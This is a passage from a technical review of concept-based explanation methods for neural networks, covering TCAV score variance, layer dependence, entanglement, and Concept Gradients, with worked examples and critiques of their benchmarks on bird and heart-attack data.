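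However, the variance of the TCAV score often stopped falling after a while. Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this to photographs whose sensitivity is at or near zero. If the true sensitivity is exactly zero, the sign of the estimate depends entirely on the error in the CAV, and is equally likely to be positive or negative however small that error becomes. Averaging over many such photographs doesn't necessarily help, because they all share the same CAV and their signs can flip together.

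They recommend splitting the random images into s groups, training a CAV on each and averaging the TCAV scores, which reduces the variance in proportion to 1/s. For users who need the vector itself, for example to edit activations, they recommend training one CAV on all the images. They also favour a simpler vector, the mean activation of the concept images minus the mean activation of the random ones. By one estimate it is about 46 times faster to compute than logistic regression, and it is at least as stable for the same amount of computation. *ConEx* (2026) also uses this difference of means. The difference need not point in the same direction as the normal of a fitted classifier, so changing the method can also change the displacement.

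Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, change the score instead of the sampling. The original TCAV score gives each photograph a vote of 0 or 1. They replace this with a smooth vote, so that the score becomes

TCAV_α = average of Φ(αS(x)) over the photographs.

Here Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals ½ at zero. The parameter α sets how steeply the vote changes. For very large α, the result is the original TCAV score, and as α approaches zero, every vote approaches ½.

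To choose α, Schnoor and colleagues assume that the measured sensitivity of a photograph is normally distributed around a true value μ, with variance σ²/N, where N now counts all the examples used to train the CAV. They derive two useful values:

- If α = √N/σ, the vote equals the probability that μ is positive, given the measured sensitivity and no prior information about μ.
- If α = √(N/(s − 1))/σ, the vote has the same mean as an average over s separately trained CAVs. Its variance is never larger, and it is about a third smaller when μ = 0.

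The noise varies between photographs, so the class score divides each photograph's sensitivity S by its own standard deviation τ, where τ² = ∇h·(Σ∇h) and Σ is the covariance matrix of the CAV. The score is the average of Φ(κS/τ) over the class, where κ is 1 for the probability version and 1/√(s − 1) for the version that matches s separate CAVs.

Suppose, in the two-pixel example, that each coordinate of the normal (4, −3) varies independently between samples, with a standard deviation of 2. With κ = 1, the four votes are 0.98, 0.87, 0.64 and 0.14, instead of 1, 1, 1 and 0. The score falls from 0.75 to 0.66, mainly because the sensitivity of 0.4 is small compared with its noise. The sensitivity of −4.4 is the largest in magnitude, but its vote is closer to ½ than the vote for 1.6, because its noise is larger too. A smooth vote therefore measures how certain the sign is, not how much the concept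 matters. As the number of examples grows, every vote with a non-zero true sensitivity approaches 0 or 1. If the true sensitivity is zero, the vote for κ = 1 is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so its variance is 1/12 instead of the original ¼, and adding examples doesn't reduce it further.

Schnoor and colleagues tested their scores on ten attributes and ten species of birds, using 40, 160 or 400 examples and repeating each setting 250 times. The original TCAV score varied most and the version matched to five separate CAVs varied least, but the ranking of the concepts hardly changed. Schnoor's group advises users to train a single CAV on all the examples. Wenkmann and Garreau's advice to train several applies to the original score, where averaging is the only way to soften the votes. Smoothing the votes gives the same benefit with one CAV, provided that the normal model is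 a good approximation and the user can estimate the noise.

The bird experiment also exposed a problem that smoothing cannot fix. A CAV computed by comparing all birds that have an attribute with all birds that lack it also picks up differences between species, because the attribute is more common in some species than in others. Schnoor and colleagues therefore computed another direction by comparing birds with and without the attribute within each species and averaging the results. The share of photographs with a positive sensitivity could differ considerably between the two directions. For the gull, moving along the all-birds direction might make the activation more gull-like in several ways as the breast whitens, whereas moving along the within-species direction would come closer to whitening the breast while keeping the species the same. Because these are different concept displacements,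 more data would make the estimate of each direction more precise, but the two would still differ.

### Choosing a layer

TCAV scores also depend on the layer at which they are computed. Nicolson and colleagues created a synthetic dataset called Elements, whose images contain simple shapes in various colours and textures, so that they would know which concepts define each class. In a small network trained on Elements, the concept "cross" had a positive influence on the class "solid red squares" at one layer and a negative influence at the next, although linear classifiers could recognise crosses with over 93 per cent accuracy at both. In a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs, "striped" had a positive influence on tigers and leopards at a late layer but no clear influence at earlier ones.

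The chain rule shows how this can happen. Let J be the Jacobian matrix of the later layer's activation with respect to the earlier one. If we move the earlier activation in the direction v₁, the later activation moves in the direction Jv₁, and the derivative of the class score is the same for both movements. But v₂, the CAV trained for the same concept at the later layer, generally points in a different direction from Jv₁. In a non-linear network, J also changes from input to input, so usually no single v₂ can match Jv₁ for every input.

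Nicolson and colleagues prove a related result for finite steps. If f maps the earlier activation to the later one, then f(a + v₁) = f(a) + v₂ can hold for every a only if f is the sum of a linear function, a constant, and a function that repeats with every step of v₁. A trained network is very unlikely to have this form.

To measure how often layers disagree, they calculated |2p − 1| for each concept and class, where p is the share of layers at which the TCAV score is above the average for random vectors. This equals 1 if all layers agree and 0 if they are evenly split. The average was 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for ResNet-50. However, 23 per cent of the values for Elements and 14 per cent of those for ResNet-50 were 0.5 or lower, meaning that at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest. They advise users to compute CAVs at several layers, which at least reveals the disagreement.

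*GCAV* (2025) tries to remove the variation in TCAV scores between layers by building one global vector for each concept across layers. With ordinary CAVs, one layer of GoogLeNet gave every concept tested a high score for zebras. With the global vectors, the scores varied much less between layers. But the method is designed to make the scores consistent, so their consistency is not evidence that they are right.

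Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026), in *E-TCAV*, use the affine case as a shortcut. If a user wants the TCAV score for one of the last five layers, they compute the CAV at the penultimate layer instead and set

TCAV = 1 if m·v > 0, and 0 otherwise.

One dot product thus replaces a separate gradient for every photograph, which cut the running time by 12 to 32 per cent in their tests. To obtain v, they divide the covariance between the activation and the concept label by the variance of the label. For yes-or-no labels, this is the difference of means again. This method gave more stable scores than a support vector machine did, a linear classifier whose boundary depends on the examples closest to it. For ResNet-50 on images of skin lesions, for example, the average standard deviation of the TCAV score fell from 0.27 to 0.11.

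The shortcut is only valid if the penultimate layer gives similar scores to the layer the user cares about. Aslam and colleagues measure agreement as one minus the average absolute difference between the TCAV scores of two layers. Across five datasets and four networks, agreement was mostly above 0.75 for the last few layers.

Part of this agreement is automatic. In ResNet-50 and Inception V3, only average pooling separates the last convolutional layer from the penultimate layer. Pooling is linear, so the difference of means after pooling equals the pooled difference of means, and both layers give the same m·v if the images are the same. The agreement of 0.955 or more that Aslam and colleagues found between these layers therefore follows from algebra and is little evidence of how the network represents concepts. DenseNet-121 has a non-linear step there, and its agreement on a dataset of celebrity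 faces was only 0.2.

Results were also uneven further back in the network. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, the agreement for ResNet-50 was 0.66 one block before the last and 0.24 four blocks before it. Support vector machines reached 0.93 and 0.44 at the same blocks, so Aslam and colleagues recommend them for complex datasets. Even where the layers agree, the shortcut can only reproduce an overall sign. Finding out whether a concept's effect differs between photographs still requires computing gradients at an earlier layer.

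### Other concepts and positions in the image

*ICON decomposition* (2026) names instability as one of two main problems with CAV scores. The other is that a concept's score includes the contributions of correlated concepts. Nicolson and colleagues call this entanglement and demonstrated it by training a network on each of two versions of the Elements dataset, one in which every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely and one in which all red objects were triangles. They tested the class "striped triangles", whose label depends only on texture and shape.

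When all combinations of concepts were equally likely, only "stripes" and "triangle" had high TCAV scores across several layers. When all red objects were triangles, "red" also had high scores. The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" had become more similar, so moving an activation towards "red" also moved it towards "triangle".

Nicolson and colleagues consider the score for "red" misleading, because the network correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles and so probably did not use their colour. Their argument is suggestive but not conclusive. Every red object in the training data was a triangle, so red could have raised the class score even though the network did not need it to classify these images correctly.

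They also found that CAVs for mutually exclusive concepts often point partly away from each other. Moving an activation along the CAV for "red" therefore also makes it less blue and less green. This is appropriate if the user wants to know what happens when a blue object turns red, but not if they want to change only "red".

A CAV can also depend on position. A convolutional layer's activation has separate numbers for different parts of the image, so if the example images have stripes only on the left, moving along the CAV will mostly change the numbers for the left side. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network with classes such as "striped triangles on the left". For this class, CAVs for stripes on the left had high TCAV scores, while the scores for stripes on the right often did not differ significantly from those of random vectors. Users can check whether a CAV depends on position by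 calculating the length of the part of the vector that belongs to each position. They can also train position-dependent CAVs on purpose to test whether a network responds to a concept differently in different places.

Nicolson and colleagues ran into several of these problems with a network they trained to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer. They wanted CAVs for features that dermatologists look for, such as irregular streaks. With random skin images as the contrast, the linear classifiers were only 50 to 65 per cent accurate. When they used images that experts had labelled as lacking the feature, accuracy rose to between 60 and 75 per cent. But the CAVs for opposite concepts, such as regular and irregular vascular structures, were then often more similar to each other than to any other CAVs, probably because both concepts had the same contrast images.

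The TCAV scores looked convincing with either set of contrast images. Many were consistent across layers, and the irregular features had high scores for malignant lesions, as a dermatologist would expect. Nicolson and colleagues still rejected the scores, because one set of CAVs came from classifiers that were barely better than guessing and the other set did not seem to represent the concepts they were labeled with.

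## Concept Gradients for concepts that are not linear

A concept activation vector points in the same direction for every photograph, so it suits concepts that rise steadily along one direction of activation space. Other concepts rise in different directions at different activations. One is "contrast" in the two-pixel example, measured by the squared difference between the pixels, (x₁ − x₂)². In terms of the activation this is a₁² − 4a₂, and its gradient is (2a₁, −4). Contrast therefore rises fastest in the direction (2, −4) at the activation (1, 0) and in the direction (12, −4) at the activation (6, 5), but a linear classifier gives the same direction for both.

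Bai and colleagues developed Concept Gradients (CG) for concepts of this kind. In place of a fixed vector, the method uses the gradient of the concept function g at each activation. The formula is the derivative along the shortest displacement,

CG = (∇f·∇g)/‖∇g‖²,

where f and g both take the activation as their input. For the contrast concept and the four gull photographs used earlier, it gives these values:

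| Pixels | Activation | ∇f | ∇g | CG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, −4) | 0.20 |
| (1, ½) | (1.5, 0.5) | (2, 1) | (3, −4) | 0.08 |
| (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, 2) | (4, −4) | 0 |
| (1, 5) | (6, 5) | (2, 10) | (12, −4) | −0.10 |

Both gradients now change from one photograph to the next. With a CAV, only ∇f does.

### Training a copy of the model

When a concept has a formula, as contrast does, the user can apply CG straight away. For "white breast", the user first has to learn g from labelled photographs. Bai and colleagues do this with a copy of the model they want to explain:

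1. Copy the trained classifier, choose a layer, and give the copy outputs for concepts instead of species.
2. Train the part of the copy that comes after the chosen layer to predict the concept labels, and leave the earlier part as it was. The classifier and its copy then compute the same activation for any photograph.
3. For each photograph, use automatic differentiation to find ∇f and ∇g at that activation.
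4. Take the dot product of the two gradients and divide it by the squared length of ∇g.

Concept Gradients follows TCAV in summarising a whole species by the share of its photographs for which CG is positive. That share is 0.5 in the table above.

Training a new network from scratch would also produce a concept function, but Bai and colleagues expect a copy of f to work better. An activation often contains the same information in several places, so two networks can predict a concept equally well from different parts of it. If g relies on different parts from f, the dot product ∇f·∇g will be small even when the concept affects f's output. A copy starts from the weights of f, so it is more likely to use the same parts.

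Training g takes more computation than fitting a linear classifier, and a flexible g needs enough labelled examples to avoid overfitting. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) proposes measures of a concept's importance that do not require this training, and cites this as an advantage over both TCAV and CG.

### The unit of the derivative

For a linear concept function g(a) = u·a + b, CG is conceptual sensitivity divided by ‖u‖, so both give the same TCAV score. But the scale matters when a user compares derivatives for different concepts.

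Bai and colleagues show this with a small network that has two inputs, x₀ and x₁. Its first layer computes h₀ = 0.01x₀ and h₁ = x₁. The next layer multiplies h₀ by 100 and leaves h₁ unchanged, and the output adds a tenth of the first result to the second. The factors of 0.01 and 100 cancel, so y = 0.1x₀ + x₁. If the concepts are x₀ and x₁ themselves, their true slopes are 0.1 and 1.

At the hidden layer, the output is 10h₀ + h₁, so its gradient is (10, 1). The concepts are 100h₀ and h₁.

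| Concept | ∇g | ∇f·∇g | Divided by ‖∇g‖ | Divided by ‖∇g‖² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₀ | (100, 0) | 1,000 | 10 | 0.1 |
| x₁ | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Conceptual sensitivity divides by the length of ∇g, which makes x₀ look ten times as important as x₁. Dividing by the squared length instead gives the true slopes, by which x₁ is ten times as important as x₀. The ranking reverses because a step of length one along h₀ changes x₀ by 100 units, and conceptual sensitivity measures the effect of that whole step.

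The first ranking compares steps of equal length in activation space, whereas CG compares equal amounts of the concepts. That description is fairer than calling the first ranking wrong, as Bai and colleagues do. Users usually want to compare equal amounts, at least when the concepts have natural units, as the area of a cell nucleus does. But if g is a network's output for "white breast" or "hooked bill", nobody knows whether one unit of the first is as much as one unit of the second. CG still gives the correct slope per unit of g, but that doesn't make the two slopes comparable.

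They also present CG as a step from correlation towards causation, arguing that a dot product of gradients captures only correlation. This is hard to accept, because CG is the same dot product divided by a positive number. The division changes the unit of the result, which still refers to the same movement of the activation.

### A test with known slopes

In the paper's 2022 preprint, Bai and colleagues tested CG on a problem with a known answer. They drew two inputs, x₀ and x₁, between −1.65 and 1.65 and defined two concepts, c₀ = sin(0.5388x₀) and c₁ = sin(0.9198x₁). The output was y = 0.3633c₀ + 0.2271c₁, so the true derivatives of y with respect to c₀ and c₁ were 0.3633 and 0.2271 at every point. They trained one network to predict y from the inputs, and two more to predict the concepts.

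The second concept is not linear in its input. Its slope is 0.92 in the middle of the range but only about 0.05 at the ends. A CAV could still have captured the concept if a hidden layer had represented it linearly, but linear classifiers fitted the concepts poorly at all three layers that Bai and colleagues tried. The mean squared error of the estimated derivatives was 0.0347 for CAV at the best of these layers and 0.0036 for CG. These correspond to root-mean-square errors of about 0.19 and 0.06, when the derivatives being estimated were 0.36 and 0.23.

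This is the most direct evidence that the method can recover a real derivative, but the published version of the paper omits it. The comparison with CAVs is less informative than it looks because Bai and colleagues compared conceptual sensitivity, which is an effect per unit of distance in a hidden layer, with slopes per unit of the concept. Some of the error may come from this mismatch of units rather than from the curvature.

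The problem was also easy for CG because each concept depended on its own input, so the gradients of the two concepts were at right angles. The shortest displacement for one concept therefore left the other unchanged, which is the condition under which the true derivatives are 0.3633 and 0.2271. The test shows that a non-linear g can be accurate enough to differentiate, but not whether the shortest displacement is right when concepts overlap, as breast and belly colour do.

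### Retrieving the attributes of birds

The main experiment in the published paper uses the bird photographs and 112 attributes that Koh and colleagues used for bottleneck models. Bai and colleagues trained three common image classifiers, Inception v3, ResNet50 and VGG16, which identified the species in 76 to 80 per cent of validation images. For each photograph, they then ranked the attributes by their CG for the bird's species, treating each attribute separately, and checked how many of the attributes that annotators had marked as present ranked near the top.

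Their measure, recall@30, is the share of the marked attributes that appear among the 30 highest-ranked ones. A random ranking would score about 0.27. (The formula in the paper divides by 30 instead of the number of marked attributes, but they can't have computed the results that way. With 30 to 40 marked attributes per photograph, recall@50 could then never exceed 0.8, and they report values up to 0.96.) The local version ranks the attributes for each photograph. The global version ranks them for each species, by the share of photographs with a positive derivative. The best results over all layers were:

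| Classifier | Method | Accuracy of g | Local recall@30 | Global recall@30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | CAV | 0.709 | 0.556 | 0.619 |
| Inception v3 | CG | 0.791 | 0.612 | 0.790 |
| ResNet50 | CAV | 0.727 | 0.557 | 0.592 |
| ResNet50 | CG | 0.793 | 0.627 | 0.827 |
| VGG16 | CAV | 0.703 | 0.525 | 0.628 |
| VGG16 | CG | 0.793 | 0.637 | 0.872 |

CG did better on all three classifiers, by 6 to 11 percentage points locally and 17 to 24 globally. The preprint has much higher figures, such as a recall@30 of 0.98 for CG on Inception v3, probably because of differences in the labels. The preprint's concept models were also far more accurate.

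These results show that CG matches the annotators' labels more often than CAVs do, but not that it describes the classifiers better. Bai and colleagues call the labels "human annotations of how relevant a concept is to the model prediction", but the annotators described birds, and their labels would be the same whatever the model did. Suppose one gull classifier relies only on the bill and another only on the plumage. Both are scored against the same list of attributes, so a method that correctly distinguished the two classifiers would score worse than one that listed everything visible on the bird.

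The benchmark also leaves out attributes whose absence matters. If a red crown would rule out a western gull, then "red crown" should have a strongly negative derivative for gull photographs, but finding it doesn't raise recall. A method could also score well without using the classifier. The function g is trained to predict the same labels that the benchmark counts, so ranking the attributes by g alone, without ∇f, might score very well. Bai and colleagues don't report this comparison, which would show how much of the recall depends on the model they are explaining.

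A good score is still some evidence, because a classifier that identifies birds well probably uses many of their visible attributes. A smaller check on photographs of 50 kinds of animal also provides some evidence. Bai and colleagues looked through the highest-ranked attributes and found no contradictions, such as "furry" for a whale. Such checks can expose a method that fails badly, for example by ranking attributes at random, but they can't show whether a plausible account of the model is correct.

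### What made the difference on the birds

Bai and colleagues also tried other ways of scaling the dot product. They ran this comparison on Inception v3, with the same concept model throughout:

| Score | Local recall@30 | Local recall@50 | Global recall@30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CG: ∇f·∇g/‖∇g‖² | 0.612 | 0.790 | 0.783 |
| ∇f·∇g | 0.601 | 0.801 | 0.783 |
| ∇f·∇g/‖∇g‖ | 0.610 | 0.799 | 0.783 |
| Cosine of the angle between ∇f and ∇g | 0.610 | 0.799 | 0.783 |

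They conclude that gradients in trained networks are well behaved, so cases like the network with slopes of 0.1 and 1 are rare in practice. But most of the agreement in the table is automatic. The global score counts only signs, and none of the four scalings changes a sign, so the global column must be the same for all four. The last two rows must also match each other locally, because the cosine divides every attribute's score in a photograph by the same number, ‖∇f‖, which leaves their order unchanged.

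The three remaining local results differ by about one percentage point, with CG slightly ahead at 30 attributes and slightly behind at 50. Dividing by ‖∇g‖², which makes CG a derivative with respect to the concept, therefore had almost no effect on the bird results. The improvement over CAVs must come from the non-linear concept model, which predicted the attributes more accurately and whose gradient can change direction between photographs. A user who only wants to rank attributes in this way could leave out the division, but it is needed to calculate how much the gull score rises per unit of whiteness. The benchmark doesn't test whether that number is right.

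### Choosing the layer

In the small network with inputs x₀ and x₁, CG gives the true slopes at every layer. Bai and colleagues present this as an advantage, but it depends on their choosing concepts that each correspond to a single coordinate at every layer. If the concept is instead the sum x₀ + x₁, CG is 0.55 at the input and about 0.10 at the hidden layer. At the input, the shortest way to raise the sum by one unit is to raise both inputs by a half. At the hidden layer, a tiny change in h₀ corresponds to a large change in x₀, so the shortest way is to raise x₀ by nearly the whole unit and x₁ by almost nothing.

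No error in f or g is involved, since both are exact and only the measurement of distance has changed. CG therefore has a version of the problem that Nicolson and colleagues found with CAVs, whose effects can differ between layers. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on the representation of the input, and they propose a rule for choosing the layer:

1. Start with a copy of the classifier in which only the last layer can change, and train it to predict the concepts.
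2. Measure its accuracy on photographs that it was not trained on.
3. Allow the layer before to change as well, train again and measure again.
4. Stop when the accuracy no longer improves, and compute CG at the activation that enters the trained part.

The rule is meant to avoid two kinds of error. A late layer may have lost information about the concept, as a bird classifier might if it had no use for leg colour, and a g that starts from such a layer would be inaccurate. An early layer keeps more information, but it also gives g more ways to predict the concept from information that f does not use. In the preprint, Bai and colleagues use information theory to define the ideal layer as the one that retains everything the photograph reveals about the concept and as little else as possible.

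They found some support for the second concern when they trained the concept model on Inception v3 with five different random seeds. The gradients of g varied more between runs when more of the network could change. A user who picks a very early layer may therefore get an answer that depends partly on the random seed.

The two versions of the paper differ on which layer works best. In the preprint, recall was highest where the accuracy of g levelled off, which is consistent with the rule. For ResNet50, this meant training from the second-to-last block (group of layers). The final layer was the worst for CG and the best for CAVs. The two methods coincide there because a g with only one layer left to train is linear.

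In the published version, Bai and colleagues report that recall peaks closer to the end, at what they call the penultimate layer. Training ResNet50 from the last block gave a global recall@30 of 0.827, compared with 0.808 from the block before, although the concept models were almost equally accurate (0.793 and 0.794). They add that training more layers can improve the accuracy of g without improving recall. The rule is a reasonable way to exclude layers that have lost the concept, but accuracy alone can't identify the best remaining layer, where "best" again means closest to the annotations.

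### Different concept models, different answers

A more serious difficulty appears when the concept model has a different architecture from the classifier. Bai and colleagues trained concept models of all three kinds for each of the three classifiers. Networks of different kinds have no hidden layer in common, so they had to compute CG at the pixels. The recall@30 was as follows:

| Classifier | Concept model: Inception v3 | Concept model: ResNet50 | Concept model: VGG16 |
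|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 0.872 | 0.535 | 0.486 |
| ResNet50 | 0.623 | 0.933 | 0.554 |
| VGG16 | 0.525 | 0.609 | 0.955 |

These figures first appeared in the preprint and are not comparable with the main results on birds. In each row, the classifier and the concept, as a person would understand it, stay the same. Only the network that represents the concept changes, and recall falls by at least 0.31.

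The starting weights also matter. When an Inception v3 concept model started from weights trained on everyday photographs instead of from the bird classifier, recall@30 fell from 0.872 to 0.577. The concept model's accuracy also fell, from 0.972 to 0.916, so a worse g could explain part of the drop in recall. Still, the model had learned the concept well enough to get about 92 per cent of the labels right, yet its gradients led to a very different ranking.

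Bai and colleagues take these results as a reason to make g as similar to f as possible. This makes sense if the aim is to avoid missing concepts the classifier uses. Two networks can agree on nearly every photograph and still respond to different pixels, because their training only rewards correct outputs on photographs like those in the data. Their gradients describe how the outputs change when the pixels change in any direction, including directions in which real photographs never vary.

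But the similarity can also make a concept look important when it isn't. Suppose the gull classifier uses only the belly, and the breast and belly have the same colour in every training photograph. A copy of the classifier already has features for the belly, so when we train it to predict "white breast", it may well rely on them. It would then label every bird in the data correctly, but its gradient would point towards whiter bellies. CG would give a large effect of "white breast" on the gull score, although whitening the breast alone would have no effect. A separately trained concept model might use the breast instead and give a derivative of zero.

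Both models label their training photographs correctly, and the labels don't determine which one matches the concept the user has in mind. The models differ in what changes along with the breast, and the user chooses between them, perhaps without noticing, by deciding how to train g. "White breast" is also a different function for each classifier. If CG is 2 for one classifier and 1 for another, the first may be more sensitive to white breasts, or the two copies of g may have learned different versions of the concept.

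Bai and colleagues also made the ResNet50 concept model more flexible by repeating its last block up to four times. Its accuracy stayed at about 0.793, and they conclude that the extra flexibility brings no benefit. Between one block and four, though, local recall@30 fell from 0.627 to 0.613, while global recall@30 rose from 0.827 to 0.857. These changes are small, but they are as large as some of the differences between layers, and they come from concept models that recognise the attributes equally well.

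### Predicting deaths after a heart attack

Bai and colleagues also applied CG to the records of 1,700 patients admitted to hospital with a heart attack. One network used 112 measurements and items of medical history to predict whether a patient would die. The concepts were 11 complications, such as a second heart attack, which the concept models predicted from the same 112 inputs. Bai and colleagues averaged the derivatives over the patients and compared the averages with what medical studies report about each complication. They averaged conceptual sensitivities in the same way, so the TCAV column below contains averages instead of the usual shares between 0 and 1.

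| Complication | CG | TCAV | Risk reported in medical studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second heart attack | 3.47 | 2.55 | Leading cause of death in patients with a weakened left ventricle |
| Chronic heart failure | 3.27 | −1.26 | About 40 per cent of severe cases die each year |
| Rupture of the heart muscle | 1.62 | 6.52 | Rare and usually fatal |
| Fluid in the lungs | 1.51 | 2.21 | 38 to 57 per cent die |
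| Complete heart block | 0.69 | 1.71 | No change in hospital deaths after adjusting for other risks |
| Dressler syndrome (inflammation around the heart) | 0.32 | −2.85 | Good prognosis |
| Chest pain after the heart attack | −1.40 | −2.85 | Only weakly linked to death from heart disease |

The CG column roughly agrees with the studies. CG's clearest success is chronic heart failure, which TCAV gives a negative score, as if it protected patients. Bai and colleagues point this out, but they don't discuss rupture of the heart muscle, where TCAV looks better. Rupture is usually fatal, so it should rank at or near the top. TCAV ranks it first of the 11 complications, while CG ranks it fourth, behind atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that one study links to a 1.5- to 1.9-fold increase in the risk of death.

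It is difficult to say how well either method did overall because the studies can't be combined into a single correct ranking. Some report deaths per year, others report deaths in hospital or risks relative to other people, and they cover different groups of patients. Bai and colleagues also give no margins of error, and a rare complication like rupture provides few examples for learning g.

The comparison also has the same weakness as the bird benchmark. Medical studies describe how dangerous a complication is for patients, whereas CG is supposed to describe how a particular network responds to it. If the network had wrongly learned that heart failure is harmless, a correct explanation would contradict the studies, and the negative TCAV score might be the more faithful one. To find out, we would need to know how the network uses the signs of heart failure in the 112 inputs, and agreement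 with medical opinion doesn't show this.

### Evidence from later work

Independent evidence on CG is scarce. *A survey on Concept-Based Approaches for Model Improvement* (Gupta and Narayanan, 2024) describes it as one of two extensions of CAVs to concepts that a linear classifier can't separate. The other, Adversarial TCAV, trains several linear classifiers on altered activations and averages their directions. This can make a concept's vector more stable, but the vector is still the same for every photograph, whereas CG's direction can vary. The survey explains both methods but doesn't test them against each other.

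Other researchers have developed benchmarks that come closer to measuring what a model uses. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) tested networks trained with and without tags added to the images. The loss of accuracy showed that the tags and the pictured objects contributed very differently to the predictions, but for the networks trained with tags, TCAV gave both high scores. The global version of CG in the bird experiment counts only the signs of the derivatives, as TCAV does, so it should have the same problem however good the concept model is. Averaging the derivatives, as Bai and colleagues did for the heart patients, would avoid this problem.

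*Hide and Seek* (2026) defines the true importance of a concept as the average change in the predicted probability of the class when the concept is covered, measured over 100 images that contain it. The paper compares the resulting ranking of concepts with the rankings from three explanation methods, including TCAV but not CG. One of the three is the paper's own method, which obtains its scores in a similar way to the benchmark, so we should expect it to do well. For language models, *LIBERTy* (2026) evaluates explanations against texts in which a concept has been changed. To represent methods based on concept vectors, it combines TCAV with ConceptSHAP, which divides the credit for a prediction among several concepts.

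Researchers don't agree on a standard test for related methods either. *Measuring the UnFaithfulness of Concept Based Explanations* (2026) finds that each new method that discovers its own concepts comes with a new measure of faithfulness, and that nobody compares these measures.

The networks that Kim and colleagues trained on photographs with more or less reliable captions would be a suitable test for CG. The concept labels are the same for all of these networks, so a method that only reproduced the labels would give the same answer for each one. Derivatives that reflect the model should change as the captions become less reliable.

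## Choosing the direction that counts as changing the concept

The shortest displacement, which Concept Gradients uses, depends on how we measure length. In the colour and shape example, the output is y = x₁ − x₂ and the concept is c = x₁, where x₁ measures colour and x₂ measures shape. The shortest displacement is (1, 0) and the derivative is 1. If we instead describe the same inputs by u = x₁ and w = x₂ − x₁, the amount by which shape exceeds colour, the output is y = −w and the concept is c = u. Their gradients, (0, −1) and (1, 0), are at right angles, so the pseudo-inverse gives a derivative of 0.

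Both calculations use the same model, input and concept. The first holds x₂ fixed while colour rises. The second holds w fixed, so shape must rise with colour. In the original coordinates, the second displacement is (1, 1), which is longer than the first, (1, 0). In the new coordinates, the first displacement becomes (1, −1) and is the longer of the two.

The shortest way to whiten a breast in a photograph generally depends on the coordinates used to describe the image. Software can store the same photograph as amounts of red, green and blue, or as one brightness and two colour differences. There is even less reason to prefer one set of coordinates inside a network, because the next layer can undo any stretching or mixing of the numbers it receives.

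### A formula for any measure of length

We can make the choice explicit with a symmetric matrix M that defines the squared length of a movement v as v·Mv, which must be positive unless v is zero. If M is the identity matrix, this is ordinary length. To find the shortest v with ∇g·v = 1, we minimise v·Mv − 2μ(∇g·v − 1), where μ is a Lagrange multiplier. Setting the slope with respect to v to zero gives Mv = μ∇g, so v = μM⁻¹∇g. The condition ∇g·v = 1 then fixes μ, and the result is

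v = M⁻¹∇g / (∇g·M⁻¹∇g).

The derivative of the output is ∇f·v, as before.

In the coordinates u and w, a movement (v₁, v₂) of colour and shape has squared length v₁² + (v₂ − v₁)², so the matrix M has rows (2, −1) and (−1, 1), and its inverse has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2). Since ∇g = (1, 0), the formula gives v = (1, 1) and a derivative of 0, as it should.

With M equal to the identity, the formula gives ∇g/‖∇g‖², the displacement of Concept Gradients. Another natural choice is M = Σ⁻¹, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs or activations across a dataset. Movements are then short in directions in which the data vary a lot, and long in directions in which they hardly vary. The displacement becomes

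v = Σ∇g / (∇g·Σ∇g).

If g is linear, the numerator of this fraction contains each coordinate's covariance with the concept, and the denominator is the concept's variance. Each coordinate therefore moves by its regression slope, which is how much it changes on average across the dataset when the concept rises by one unit. If f is linear too, the derivative is the slope from regressing the output on the concept.

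For the peppers that grow longer as they redden, suppose that shape equals colour plus some unrelated variation. The formula then gives (1, 1) and a derivative of 0, which answers the question about peppers on the plant. If colour and shape are uncorrelated in the data, it gives (1, 0) and a derivative of 1. It also handles the case of two inputs that are always equal, where the model uses one and the concept function uses the other. Concept Gradients gives zero there, whereas the covariance gives v = (1, 1) and a derivative of 1. (Σ has no inverse in this case, but the formula for v needs only Σ itself.)

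The covariance also removes the dependence on coordinates. If we stretch or mix the coordinates, Σ changes with them, and v still describes the same change to the input. But v now depends on the dataset. In bird photographs where white breasts usually come with white bellies, moving along v whitens both.

Choosing M leaves as much freedom as choosing v directly, because every concept displacement is the shortest one for some M. Given any v with ∇g·v = 1, we can set

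M⁻¹ = vvᵀ + I − ∇g∇gᵀ/‖∇g‖².

Multiplying this by ∇g gives v, so the formula returns the displacement we started with. For example, under a suitable M, the shortest displacement is (−3, 5), which raises the mean brightness of the two pixels without changing the gull score. Being the shortest is therefore a reason to use a displacement only if there is a separate reason to measure length that way.

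### Reading a concept and moving with it

A common reason ordinary length gives the wrong displacement is that the concept function uses some coordinates only to cancel unrelated variation. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, a₁ = c + n and a₂ = n, where c is the concept and n is something unrelated, such as the photograph's exposure. Subtracting the second from the first gives the concept exactly, so the best concept function is g = a₁ − a₂, with gradient (1, −1). Yet when the concept rises by one unit and the exposure stays the same, the activation moves by (1, 0). The gradient has a second component only because g uses a₂, which contains no information about the concept, to cancel the exposure.

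Now let the output be f = a₁ + a₂. Its slope is 0 along (1, −1) and 1 along (1, 0). In terms of the underlying quantities, f = c + 2n, so raising c by one unit at fixed exposure raises f by 1. The shortest displacement, (½, −½), also raises c by one unit, but it lowers n by half a unit, and the two effects on f cancel. A user who followed this direction would wrongly conclude that the concept doesn't affect the output, even though g measures the concept perfectly.

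If c and n are uncorrelated, the covariance formula gives (1, 0) and the right slope. If n tends to rise by k when c rises by one, the formula gives (1 + k, k) and a slope of 1 + 2k. This slope describes how the output tends to differ between photographs with more and less of the concept, including the effect of the accompanying difference in exposure.

### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists encountered this problem when they trained classifiers on brain recordings. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes a filter, the weights that extract a signal from the measurement channels, from a pattern, the strength and sign with which the signal appears in each channel. Its first example is the one above, with a heartbeat in place of the exposure. The best filter gives both channels weights of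 equal size, although only one contains the signal.

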